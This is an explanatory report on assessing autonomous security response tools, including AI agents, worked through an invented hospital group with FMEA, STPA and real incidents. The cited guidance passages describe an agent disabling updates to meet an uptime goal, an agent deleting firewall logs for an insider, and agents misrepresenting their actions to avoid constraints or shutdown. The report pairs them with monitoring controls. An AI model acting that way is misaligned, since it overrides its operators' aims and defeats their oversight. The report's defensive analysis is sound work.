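# Assessing the risk of letting an AI tool take security actions on its own

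## What it means to give an AI tool control of security actions

Security software monitors an organisation's computers, accounts and network traffic for signs of an attack. Some of it acts without human approval, as antivirus programs have done for decades when they quarantine infected files. Newer tools can go much further, cutting a computer off from the network, locking an employee out of every system at once, or changing which parts of the network may exchange data. Many of them use AI to decide when to act. Each of these is a response action, a change that a security tool makes to stop a suspected attack.

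An organisation that lets a tool take response actions on its own responds faster, but the tool will sometimes be wrong. To the people affected, a wrong response can look much like an attack, since they cannot log in and their machines stop working. A wrongful action is one the tool takes when there was no attack, or against the wrong target. A missed action is one it should have taken but did not. Reducing one usually increases the other, because a tool set to act on weaker evidence will miss fewer actions but take more wrongful ones. Before handing over control, the organisation has to work out how much of each it can tolerate, and for which actions.

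### From alert to action

Computers, firewalls and applications keep logs, which are records of what happens on them. A large organisation produces more logs than its staff could read, so it feeds them into a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for Australia's cyber security, describes how this works. The platform converts the logs to a common format, since one product may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress". It compares the activity with a baseline of normal business, a set of rules and usually current intelligence about attackers. It raises an alert when something does not fit.

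A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform then matches the alert to a playbook, a prepared set of instructions for one type of event. It sends the instructions to the firewall, the login system or the protective software on each computer, which carries them out.

At an invented hospital group, a ward clerk's account logs in to a pharmacy computer at three in the morning and starts a scripting tool that no clerk has used before. Either event alone would mean little. The SIEM platform connects the two and raises an alert, and the playbook for a suspected stolen account disables the account and isolates the computer. If an intruder had the clerk's password, the hospital has stopped a break-in early. But if the clerk was covering for a colleague and running a script that the IT desk had sent her, the pharmacy has needlessly lost the use of a computer.

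A mistake at one stage of this chain affects the later stages. If an organisation collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that hold the list of accounts and permissions), no playbook will start for an intruder on the other two. Rules that raise alerts too readily tire the staff, who begin to miss real events, and once a SOAR platform acts on the alerts, any false alarm can lead to a wrong action.

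The common response actions are these:

- Isolating a computer cuts it off from the network while leaving it reachable by the security tool, so that staff can still examine it. Malware on the machine can no longer spread through the network. The person at the keyboard loses the network too.
- Disabling an account stops anyone, the owner included, from logging in with it. Sessions already open may carry on unless the tool ends those as well. Some accounts belong to programs, and disabling one of them can halt a service that nobody had connected with it.
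- Blocking an address makes the firewall drop traffic to or from one place on the internet, typically a server from which an intruder sends commands. Unrelated websites can share an address, so a block may take out more than its target.
- Quarantining a file moves it to a locked store where no program can run it. Staff can usually restore it later.
- Changing a firewall rule alters which parts of the network may exchange data. One rule can separate a whole department from its servers.
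- Installing a patch replaces a piece of software with a corrected version and so closes a weakness. It often needs a restart, and the new version may not work with other software on the machine.

Patching differs slightly from the other actions because it fixes a weakness but doesn't by itself remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. It is on the list because tools increasingly patch without being asked, and because a bad patch can stop as many machines as isolating them by mistake.

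### What makes the decision

Vendors sell all kinds of security products as AI, and buyers learn little from the label. Rhode (2023), in *AI for Security*, a guide for the UK's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, observed that people use the term loosely, often for what is really statistics. It is more useful to ask what determines, at the moment of action, whether a particular computer is taken offline.

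With a fixed playbook, people write down the conditions and the action in advance, and the software checks whether the conditions hold. The same alert always produces the same action, and an assessor can read the playbook and know what it will do. It goes wrong when circumstances differ from what the people who wrote it had in mind. Suppose the invented hospital has a playbook that isolates any computer copying thousands of files in a few minutes, a sensible precaution against ransomware, which encrypts files in bulk. One Saturday the IT team moves every department to new storage. Each computer meets the condition, so the software follows the playbook and isolates them one after another.

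The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured or maintained platform can misclassify regular behaviour as an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt services. In its guide, it recommends that security staff choose which parts of the response to automate, that developers check the effect on in-house software, and that lawyers or compliance staff look at the consequences. It also considers SOAR platforms, the simplest of the three kinds of tool, usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

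A trained classifier is a statistical model that engineers fit to past examples of activity, often with labels marking which were harmful. It scores each new event, and the tool acts when the score passes a threshold. Nobody writes the rule that determines the score, and it can be hard to explain afterwards why an event scored as it did. By Rhode's account, the products on sale in 2023 generally used a classifier to detect the attack and a fixed rule to choose the response. Vendors kept these steps separate because responses that nobody had explicitly programmed might interrupt the business in unforeseen ways.

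A classifier fitted to last year's activity gradually loses accuracy as attackers change their methods and the organisation changes its habits, a problem known as concept drift. Most models also work reliably only within certain bounds, and Rhode advises having a human or automated backup for when a model operates outside them. Classifiers that look for anomalies find unusual activity, and a human analyst then has to establish whether it is a threat. An organisation that connects such a classifier directly to a response action removes the analyst's check, perhaps without realising that anyone was making it.

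An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan steps and software tools to carry them out. Given a goal, such as containing an intrusion, it reads logs, runs searches and chooses actions without a preset order. This makes it attractive for incidents that no playbook covers, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything it might do unless other software restricts it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two examples close to the work of a security team. In one, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots, which meets its goal in a way its owners never wanted. In the other, an organisation gives a patching agent broad permission to write to its file systems, and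 a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting logs that might have exposed the insider, though it should never have had the power to delete them.

The agencies add that an agent can state falsehoods confidently, that its small errors can grow over a series of actions, and that the agent may act differently when given instructions that look identical. Because of this variability, an assessor learns less from one successful test of an agent than from one successful test of a playbook, and needs many runs to learn how the agent usually behaves.

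Real products combine these designs. A classifier may trigger an agent, and an agent may finish by starting a playbook. When an agent starts a playbook, the playbook limits which actions are possible, but the agent still decides whether and where to take them, so the assessor has to examine both.

### Where the person stands

Choosing the kind of tool is separate from choosing how much humans are involved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) drew the usual distinction between three degrees of human involvement in interim advice on AI agents, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026. Turner lists the three degrees in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

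With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the tool takes it. In the invented hospital, the night analyst receives a request to isolate the pharmacy computer, and the computer stays connected until she agrees. With a human on the loop, the tool isolates the computer at once while the analyst watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the tool isolates the computer and nobody reviews the decision.

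Any of the three kinds of tool can run in any of these ways. For example, a simple playbook can run unattended, while a very capable agent can be limited to proposing actions. The same tool can also have different settings for different actions, such as quarantining files on its own but asking before it disables an account. Describing a tool as having "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete without specifying for which actions.

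"On the loop" is the loosest of the three terms. It covers an analyst who is watching the screen and ready to stop the tool, but people may also use it for an analyst who is on call for several other tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on agents cautions that an agent's processes can outpace human monitoring, in which case the analyst learns of a mistake after it has happened. *keeping critical national infrastructure safe*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, asks organisations to define the operator's role clearly wherever they expect one to work in the loop. Organisations need to test how well people perform either role under pressure, because having an approval button does not show that people will use it well.

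### Three questions for the assessment

For every action the tool would control, an assessment has to establish what happens if the tool is wrong, how an operator can intervene, and what stops one error from becoming a catastrophe.

The questions go back to NCSC guidance on what it then called intelligent security tools. The wording below comes from a summary for businesses by the law firm CMS, not from the NCSC. The summary is undated, but the NCSC published a blog post on the same subject, *Intelligent security tools* (2019), which is dated 29 July 2019 in a news aggregator's record and 31 July in a second record. That places the guidance at about 2019, well before anyone was selling agents built on language models.

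On error, CMS has businesses ask what the impact would be if the tool were wrong, and whether it touches any core business function. On intervention, the firm points out that staff may find it hard to tell if and when to overrule a tool, that whoever holds that responsibility should feel empowered to use it, and that some tools offer no opportunity to intervene. CMS covers the third question more loosely, asking whether the tool can "fail safely", without unnecessary risk to people or the organisation, whether the business needs a kill switch, and what its "plan B" is when the tool is down. These safeguards are mostly for a tool that breaks or has to be switched off. Separate controls are needed for a tool that is running normally but repeating one mistake across a thousand computers.

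CMS also first considers whether the business could solve its problem by changing what it already does. If a hospital's problem is that nobody answers alerts at weekends, a better rota may be cheaper than an AI tool, and it avoids the risk of the tool isolating the pharmacy by mistake.

### The dispute over speed

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC New Zealand, dated 1 May 2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. In its short version, which New Business appears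 to have reprinted, the NCSC also tells organisations to start small.

The opposing argument is that attackers no longer leave time for approval. Gerald Beuchelt, the security chief of Acronis, told Assured Intelligence (2025), "We need AI to fight AI." He thinks people cannot keep up with the volume and speed of attacks, so AI tools should find the patterns, filter out the noise and even begin an automated response before a person steps in. Acronis sells security software and has an interest in this conclusion. The article also reports that detections of social engineering and email fraud rose from 20% to 26% over a year, but this statistic measures how common such attacks are, not how fast an intrusion moves.

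The argument does have a definite shape, and an organisation can test it with its own numbers. Say an intruder needs *A* minutes to get from the first computer to something that matters. The tool needs *D* minutes to raise an alert, a person needs *P* minutes to approve the response, and the action takes *E* minutes to carry out. Asking for approval works only while

*D* + *P* + *E* < *A*.

Removing the human approver shortens the response only by the approval time, *P*. In a made-up example where detection takes 10 minutes, approval 15 and the action 1, the response takes 26 minutes. That beats an intruder who needs 30 minutes but not one who needs 20. Without the approver, the response takes 11 minutes and beats both. But if detection takes 25 minutes, the response is too slow for the faster intruder even without the approver, and the organisation has given up its check on wrongful actions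 without gaining any protection against that intruder.

Neither the six agencies nor Beuchelt gives a 2026 figure for *A*, or for the share of organisations that already let tools act alone. The agencies write only that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. In 2023 Rhode reported that fully autonomous responses seemed too risky and that automated defence driven by machine learning was not yet commercially available, but warned that this might soon change. Surveys of adoption can produce almost any percentage depending on what they count as acting alone, because nearly every organisation with antivirus software lets a tool quarantine files alone, while far fewer would let an agent disable a director's account. The exact question matters even more when the survey comes from a firm that sells automated response.

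The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The May 2026 guidance is about agents built on language models, while the speed argument is about automation, which includes fixed playbooks. The Australian Signals Directorate, which led the cautious guidance on agents, had written a year earlier that automated response lets defenders match the speed of attackers who use automated techniques. An organisation can accept everything Beuchelt says about speed and respond with a playbook that isolates a computer in seconds. The remaining dispute is over fast attacks that no playbook covers. Only an agent could choose a response in time, but these are also the cases where its choice is hardest to predict.

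The NCSC's August advice is more flexible than the May text. According to Turner, it says organisations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, then choose controls to match, with human oversight and technically enforced limits for the riskier uses. The NCSC suggests that organisations may first want to run agents during office hours, when more people are around to oversee them, and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. However, approval tends to be slowest on nights and weekends, so this approach delays automatic responses for the hours when they would save the most time, which is probably the benefit the organisation wanted most.

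Each organisation also has to define "low-risk" for itself. Under the May guidance, organisations should classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. The same action can belong in different classes depending on its target. Isolating a spare laptop in the invented hospital's reception is low-risk by any definition, but isolating the server that holds the drug charts is not, even though the tool sends much the same command for both.

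## Listing the tool's actions and working out what each could damage

The assessment begins with a list of every action the tool could take and the systems it could take each one on, because the harm from a response action depends on its target. For each entry, the assessor works out how much harm the tool could cause if it made a mistake.

In the rest of this report, the invented hospital group owns 4,000 laptops and 300 servers. The servers hold patient records, drug charts and laboratory results, and a few control or monitor equipment in the buildings. The group is considering a security tool that can isolate any of these machines, and has not yet decided which actions need a person's approval.

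### Starting from the permissions

A tool's possible actions depend on its credentials, the accounts and keys it uses to log in to other systems. The assessor should look up what the tool's accounts are allowed to do in each system, because a vendor's brochure describes what the tool is meant to do. If an account is allowed to delete files, deletion goes on the list even if nobody plans to use it. This list would have shown the danger in advance in the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the patching agent that deleted the firewall logs.

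The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations often grant agents overly broad access at the design stage, and that agents can also gain it through configuration mistakes or inherited roles. An account inherits a role when someone adds it to a group, which gives it the group's permissions. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent, and an attacker later uses those permissions to change contracts and approve payments.

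For each action on the list, the assessor records:

- Targets: every machine, account or file the permission covers, including those the tool is not supposed to touch.
- Reach: the largest number of systems or people that one decision, or one repeated fault, can affect before someone stops it. The two numbers can differ enormously, so both belong in the record.
- Reversibility: whether staff can undo the action, and what stays lost afterwards.
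- Time to undo: how long it takes from the moment the tool acts until people can work again. This includes the time to notice the problem and find its cause.
- Who is harmed: the people who use the system, and the people who depend on them. A nurse uses the drug charts, but it is the patient who may get the wrong dose.

The time to undo one action says little about the time to undo thousands. If *n* machines each need *r* hours of a technician's time, and *k* technicians share the work, the repair takes

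*n* × *r* / *k* hours

once they know what to do. If the invented group had to send someone to each of its 4,000 laptops for a quarter of an hour, 20 technicians would need 4,000 × 0.25 / 20 = 50 hours, or just over two days of work around the clock. If staff can release all the laptops from one console, the same mistake might cost an hour. The assessor should find out which of the two applies, and whether the console would still work in the circumstances that made it necessary.

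If an AI agent may run any command on a server, the assessor has to list the permission itself and score it by the worst command it allows. Permissions that are harmless on their own can also cause damage together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can read events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason. Each step was part of the agent's job, so the assessor also has to consider what an agent can read together with where it can send information.

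### A severity scale based on the organisation's own limits

The organisation should settle its severity scale before it scores any action, or people may adjust the scale to suit a tool they already want. Words like "major" and "significant" will not help much, because two assessors will read them differently. Limits in hours are better. The people who run each service should set them, because they know how long they can work without it before someone is at risk.

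The clinicians in the invented group give a limit of four hours without patient records, because the wards keep printed summaries. The limit is two hours without laboratory results or scan reports, and one hour without the drug charts. The group then defines four levels.

| Level | What happens | Example in the invented hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | People work more slowly, but no department loses anything it needs | A nurse walks to another laptop |
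| 2, moderate | A department loses something it needs but has a tested workaround | A clinic takes bookings on paper |
| 3, serious | A vital service stops and returns within its limit | Patient records are down for 90 minutes |
| 4, critical | A vital service stays down past its limit, someone could be physically hurt, or vital records are lost for good | Drug charts are down for 90 minutes |

The same 90 minutes counts as level 3 for one server and level 4 for another.

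The group scores each action by the worst target it could hit. For now, it ignores safeguards such as approvals and caps on the number of actions, because it will use the scores to decide which safeguards it needs. Some organisations will want extra criteria, such as money lost or a legal duty to report, and can set limits for those in the same way.

### Six actions in the invented group

The group expected five of the six actions in its inventory. The assessor discovered the sixth, deleting files on servers, only by looking up the tool's permissions and finding that someone had added the tool's account to the backup administrators' group.

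| Action | Targets and reach | Time to undo, and what stays lost | Who is harmed | Severity: once / repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Any of 4,000; all of them if a fault repeats | 10 minutes for one; 50 hours for all if each needs a visit. Unsaved work may be lost | The user, and patients if whole wards lose their laptops | 1 / 4 |
| Isolate a server | Any of 300; a single server can serve every ward | 90 minutes, including checks that the data are complete | Patients and staff at every site | 4 / 4 |
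| Disable an account | Any staff or program account | 15 minutes for a clerk; 90 minutes for the program account that delivers laboratory results | The owner, or everyone who uses the program | 3 / 4 |
| Block an internet address | Any address, for all sites at once | 30 minutes, for one block or for all of them | Patients waiting for scan reports from an outside firm | 3 / 3 |
| Quarantine a file on a laptop | Any file; the same file on all 4,000 if a fault repeats | 5 minutes for a document; 50 hours if Windows needs the file on every laptop | The user, or a department whose software needs the file | 2 / 4 |
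| Delete a file on a server | Any file on any of 300 servers | Several hours from a backup. Anything written since the last backup is lost for good | Patients whose records are incomplete | 4 / 4 |

The number of mistaken actions matters less than whether staff can reverse them together. Wrongly isolating one laptop is the least severe action on the list, but it becomes critical if the tool repeats the mistake across the group. Wrongly blocking addresses doesn't get much worse with repetition, because the network team can clear all the blocks from one list in a single step.

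The table also shows that a fault disabling every account would lock out the administrators who would have to restore them. The group therefore needs at least one emergency account that the tool has no permission to disable. For each repair, the assessor should check what it depends on (the network, an account, the tool itself) and whether the action could disable that too.

The tool doesn't need the sixth action, deleting files on servers, so the group can remove the tool's account from the backup administrators' group and delete the row. Removing a permission usually takes less work than designing controls around it.

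### Wrongful actions at real organisations

On 21 April 2010 an update from the security firm McAfee made its antivirus software mistake svchost.exe, a file Windows needs in order to run, for a virus. The software quarantined the file, and computers without it restarted repeatedly. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, identified the affected version of Windows as XP Service Pack 3. Police departments and hospitals in the United States were among those hit, according to The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010).

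The percentage of customers or computers affected is a poor measure of severity. McAfee said its faulty update affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. But eWEEK's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reports that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without trauma injuries while they dealt with the problem, which would be level 4 on the invented group's scale.

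Quarantine is normally one of the easiest actions to undo, and in principle that was true in this case. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* describes how to repair a computer by installing a small extra file that suppresses the false detection, then restoring svchost.exe from quarantine. McAfee also released a tool that restored the file, and warned customers not to restart an affected computer before repairing it, according to the instructions in 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix*.

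The hard part was getting the repair to the computers. Many organisations used McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator to distribute updates across their networks. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* noted that this product appeared to have spread the bad update faster, and that staff could not use it to undo the damage because affected computers lost their network connection. An assessor who estimated that staff could reverse a quarantine from the console in minutes would have been right for almost every file, but wrong for this one.

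Nothing in these accounts suggests that machine learning was involved. McAfee's researchers had created the detection to deal with a real threat to Windows system files, and a company spokesperson told eWEEK that it had passed quality testing.

Microsoft had a similar failure on 13 January 2023. An update to Defender, its security software for Windows, contained a faulty detection pattern for a rule meant to stop programs embedded in Office documents from misusing Windows functions. Where organisations had set the rule to block, Defender deleted shortcuts from the Start menu, the desktop and the taskbar. The programs were still installed, but staff who relied on the shortcuts could not find them. Microsoft corrected the pattern and published a script that recreated shortcuts for common programs, but it could not restore every lost shortcut. This error also came from a rule and a faulty pattern,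 and Microsoft did not attribute it to machine learning.

In a milder case in April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, marked genuine messages from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft said the model had flagged them because they resembled messages used in spam attacks, and the company went back to an earlier version. The messages went to the wrong place, but people could still recover them.

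In these three cases, the way the tool made decisions did not determine how severe the damage was. Patterns and rules produced the more damaging actions, while the learned model did the least harm because its action was easy to reverse. Three cases prove little about how often each kind of tool errs, especially as the press rarely hears about a tool that wrongly isolates one laptop. But they support scoring the action before considering how sophisticated the tool is.

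### Going through the tool part by part

The table lists what the tool can do, but an assessor also needs to find the ways it could go wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a long-established engineering method, analysts go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes how to rank the results. The analysts score the severity of the effect, the probability that it will occur and the difficulty of detecting the cause, each from 1 to 5, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125.

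(The detection scale in that paper runs the other way, with 5 for causes that existing controls will very probably detect. Multiplying by it would give the highest priority to the easiest faults to spot. An assessor should give the high score to faults that are hard to detect, as FMEA usually does.)

In the invented group, the parts include the software that collects logs, the classifier that scores them, the playbook, and the program on each laptop that isolates it. The log collector could stop collecting from one site. The classifier could score a software update as an attack. The program on a laptop could crash and ignore commands. Going through the parts this way quickly produces a useful list of faults, and each fault points to a repair or a spare.

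Ranking entries by the product of their scores can put a nuisance ahead of a danger to patients. Suppose the group uses its own four levels for severity. Wrongly isolating a single ward laptop might score 1 for severity, 5 for probability and 2 for detection, which gives 10. Wrongly isolating the drug-chart server might score 4, 1 and 2, which gives 8. The group can avoid this problem by sorting entries by severity first and using the product only to rank those within the same level.

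A deeper limitation of FMEA is that it covers one cause at a time. It was also made for hardware, but people have long applied it to software. VDA QMC's *VDA TRS Yellow Volume* (2025) notes that risk analysis in the car industry still typically relies on methods designed mainly for hardware, although software now runs many of the functions that affect safety.

Software can do harm even when no part of it has failed. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* gives an example from Washington state, where a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, they moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them and they blocked the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. This security tool took a wrongful action while working as its makers intended, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would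 have missed the problem.

The same could happen in the invented group. Suppose the patient records run on two servers, with the second ready to take over from the first. An intruder gets into the first server, and the tool correctly isolates it. The second server takes over and copies thousands of files to bring itself up to date. The copying triggers the group's ransomware playbook, so the tool isolates the second server as well, and every ward loses the patient records. The tool, the playbook and the second server all did what their designers specified. An analyst using FMEA might well list "playbook mistakes copying for ransomware" as a fault, but would probably record the effect as the loss of one server with another in reserve.

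### Asking four questions of each action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could lead to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for AI agents in their May 2026 guidance, along with its security version, STPA-Sec. They say the traditional method of analyzing components separately is insufficient because agents' risks often come from interactions between components.

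The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the situations that could lead to them, which STPA calls hazards. The invented group has two hazards: staff cannot use a vital service (H1), and an intruder can reach more systems (H2). Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls what. The group's analysts instruct the tool, the tool instructs the software on each computer, and information about what happened flows back. For each command, they then ask how it could lead to a hazard. According to Leveson, there are only four ways, shown here for the command "isolate this computer".

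| How the command could be unsafe | In the invented hospital group | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does not give it | The tool leaves a laptop connected while ransomware on it is encrypting a ward's shared files | H2 |
| The tool gives it wrongly | The tool isolates the drug-chart server during a medicine round when there is no attack | H1 |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool isolates the first records server before the second has taken over, or isolates a laptop after the intruder has moved on to a server | H1, H2 |
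| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The tool reconnects a laptop that still has malware on it, or keeps a clean laptop isolated all night because nobody has closed the alert | H2, H1 |

The last row applies only to actions that last for some time. If a product has separate commands to isolate and to release, the analysts can examine each one separately, and they will find the same problems as commands given too early or too late. The second row also includes commands that are the right kind of action but do too much or too little. The tool might cut off a whole ward when isolating one laptop would have been enough, or block a laptop's internet traffic but leave it able to infect neighbouring machines.

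Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the command unsafe. "The tool isolates a server" can't be judged safe or unsafe until the analysts add that there is no attack and a medicine round is under way. The entry should describe the actual circumstances and leave out why the tool misjudged them, which comes later. The analysts can then reverse each entry to get a requirement, such as "The tool must not isolate the first records server until the second has taken over."

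They look for causes only after that. The tool might isolate the drug-chart server because its inventory still lists the machine as a test server, because a message about the medicine round arrived late, or because an attacker falsified the information. A better classifier would not help if the cause is a wrong inventory.

Working through the four questions also reveals conflicts between requirements. If ransomware has reached the drug-chart server during a medicine round, isolating the server creates one hazard and leaving it connected creates the other. STPA provides no way to resolve this conflict and no probabilities, so the hospital's clinicians and security staff have to decide together which loss they would rather risk, preferably before an attack.

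Doshi and colleagues adapted the method for AI agents. They list everyone the agent affects, directly or indirectly, and what each person values, then reverse each value to get a possible loss. They turn the resulting requirements into rules that separate software can check before an agent's command goes through. One rule for their calendar agent is that it must email every attendee immediately after any change to an event. The hospital could likewise require a message to the ward after every isolation. Doshi and colleagues tested their approach on a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent's possible steps. Software searching the model quickly found ways for private information to leak when the rules were absent, but found none in the sequences it searched once they were added. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

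Researchers disagree about how much more STPA finds than FMEA. Leveson, who developed STPA, writes that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in much less time. Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision, and concluded that the methods gave similar results. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students tried the methods on safety-critical software. Their average effectiveness was 12% higher with STPA than with FMEA, but they needed 22 minutes longer, which contradicts Leveson's claim that STPA saves time.

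None of these comparisons involved a security tool or an AI agent, so the case for STPA here rests mainly on the argument about interactions. That argument is a good one for a tool that responds to other systems, as the ferry example shows. The invented group can use both methods, running a quick FMEA on the tool's parts and then applying the four questions, starting with the actions that reach level 4 with a single mistake.

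### When the tool is down, or its report is wrong

The assessment should also cover what happens if the tool fails to act. If it stops working during an attack, none of the responses it would have taken will happen. Staff may also be less able to respond by hand than they were before the organisation bought the tool, because they lose skills they no longer practise. A security product can also crash computers without taking any response action, as CrowdStrike's did after a faulty update in July 2024.

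An outage of the tool is worse if it begins after the tool has isolated some computers. An isolated computer accepts commands only from the tool, so nobody can release it from the console during the outage. The invented group should ask the vendor whether isolation ends automatically after a set time, whether a technician can end it at the computer, and how long that takes. If a technician had to visit each of 4,000 laptops, releasing them all would again take 50 hours. The group should also list an outage of the tool as a separate entry, with a severity level and a time to restore.

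A tool can also misreport its own actions. Leveson warns analysts about control software that proceeds as if an earlier command succeeded, particularly when it gets no feedback on whether the command worked. Suppose the invented tool sends a command to isolate a laptop that has just lost its wireless connection, and immediately records it as isolated. The analyst closes the alert, so nobody is watching when the laptop reconnects twenty minutes later, still infected. The tool could equally report that it has released a ward's laptops while the nurses still cannot reach the drug charts.

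People make decisions based on such reports, so a wrong report can turn a small fault into a large one. Leveson describes a Tupolev airliner that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The sensors that detect weight on the wheels did not register the landing, so the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and raised the engine power to stop faster. The aircraft accelerated and hit an embankment.

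An AI agent may misreport its actions even when no message is lost. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent what it has done to avoid constraints or shutdown. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the system logs, and they advise organisations to run agents where they cannot write to those logs. To check that a laptop has been isolated, staff can compare the tool's report with the network equipment's own record of whether the laptop is still exchanging traffic. If an action can be confirmed only through the product's own reports, that belongs in the assessment.

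### When the damage is physical

Operational technology means computer systems that control machinery. These systems run dams, water treatment works and traffic signals. In a hospital, they control the ventilation in the operating theatres and monitor the fridges that store blood. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published guidance on using AI with these systems, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*.

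The guidance covers AI in general, mostly for jobs such as predicting when a machine needs maintenance. But it also mentions autonomous defence that covers both office systems and operational technology, and it places this defence on the business network. A tool bought to protect office computers may therefore have permission to act on equipment that can hurt people, which is a good reason to look up every target a permission covers.

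CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments. They also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They treat false alarms as a hazard too, because a false alarm can stop equipment for no reason or distract an operator at a bad moment, which may lead to further mistakes.

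The agencies want organisations to have a failsafe that returns any process using AI to ordinary automation or manual control, and procedures for bypassing or replacing the AI system. Staff must therefore remain able to run the equipment without AI. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as separate temperature sensors or their own senses.

The guidance includes an invented example assessment of an AI system that predicts when an industrial generator will fail. The assessment has a clear goal, a list of the people affected and measurable requirements, but the only risk it lists is that staff replace equipment too early. It omits the opposite error, in which the system misses a failure and the generator stops without warning, even though the system is meant to prevent such failures. Asking the first STPA question, what happens if the command is not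 given, would have identified this error.

For the invented hospital group, the physical cases change some of the scores. One of its 300 servers collects temperatures from the blood fridges and alerts staff when a fridge gets too warm. If the tool wrongly isolates this server, the fridges keep running and nobody on the wards notices. The server would probably be at level 1 in the inventory, since no vital service has stopped. But if a fridge then fails during the night, nobody receives the alert. Staff can reconnect the server in minutes, but they cannot make warmed blood safe to use again. The group moves the server to level 4 and asks the building engineers which other machines on the list are connected to physical equipment.

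## Estimating how often the tool will be wrong

The severity scores measure how much damage a mistake would do, but not how often to expect one. A vendor asked about frequency may give an accuracy figure such as 98%. Even if that figure is correct, it may be almost useless for estimating how many computers the tool will wrongly isolate.

### How a tool can be 98% accurate and usually wrong

Suppose the invented hospital group's systems raise 10,000 alerts a month, and 100 of them come from real attacks. The tool proposes an action for 95 of those 100 and for 198 (2%) of the 9,900 harmless alerts.

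| | Real attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool proposes an action | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Tool does nothing | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all alerts that the tool handled correctly, here (95 + 9,702) / 10,000, or 98%. Nearly all of that comes from harmless alerts the tool left alone, and a tool that never acted would score 99%.

Precision is the share of the tool's proposed actions that were right. Here it is 95 / 293, or about 32%. If the group let the tool carry out every proposal, two in three would be wrongful actions, or between six and seven a day.

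To calculate precision for any organisation, the assessor needs the base rate *b* (the share of alerts that come from real attacks), the catch rate *c* (the share of attacks the tool acts on, which researchers call recall) and the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless alerts it acts on):

precision = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For the invented group, this is 0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02), or 32%, as before. A vendor can improve *c* and *f*, but *b* depends on the customer. The next table shows the same tool with different numbers of attacks.

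| Attacks in 10,000 alerts | Right proposals | Wrongful proposals | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 98% | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 98% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 98% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 97% | 98% |

Published base rates differ just as widely. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI agents that handle alerts, cites research in which close to 99% of alerts were false and industry reports in which 40–45% were. An organisation therefore has to measure the rate among its own alerts.

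Even if the tool caught all 100 attacks on the invented group, its precision would rise only to 34%. To reach 90%, it could raise no more than about 10 false alarms a month, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.1%.

### Running a trial without control

The group can measure these rates on its own systems before it lets the tool act on its own. In a trial often called shadow mode, the tool receives live data and records what it would have done, but changes nothing.

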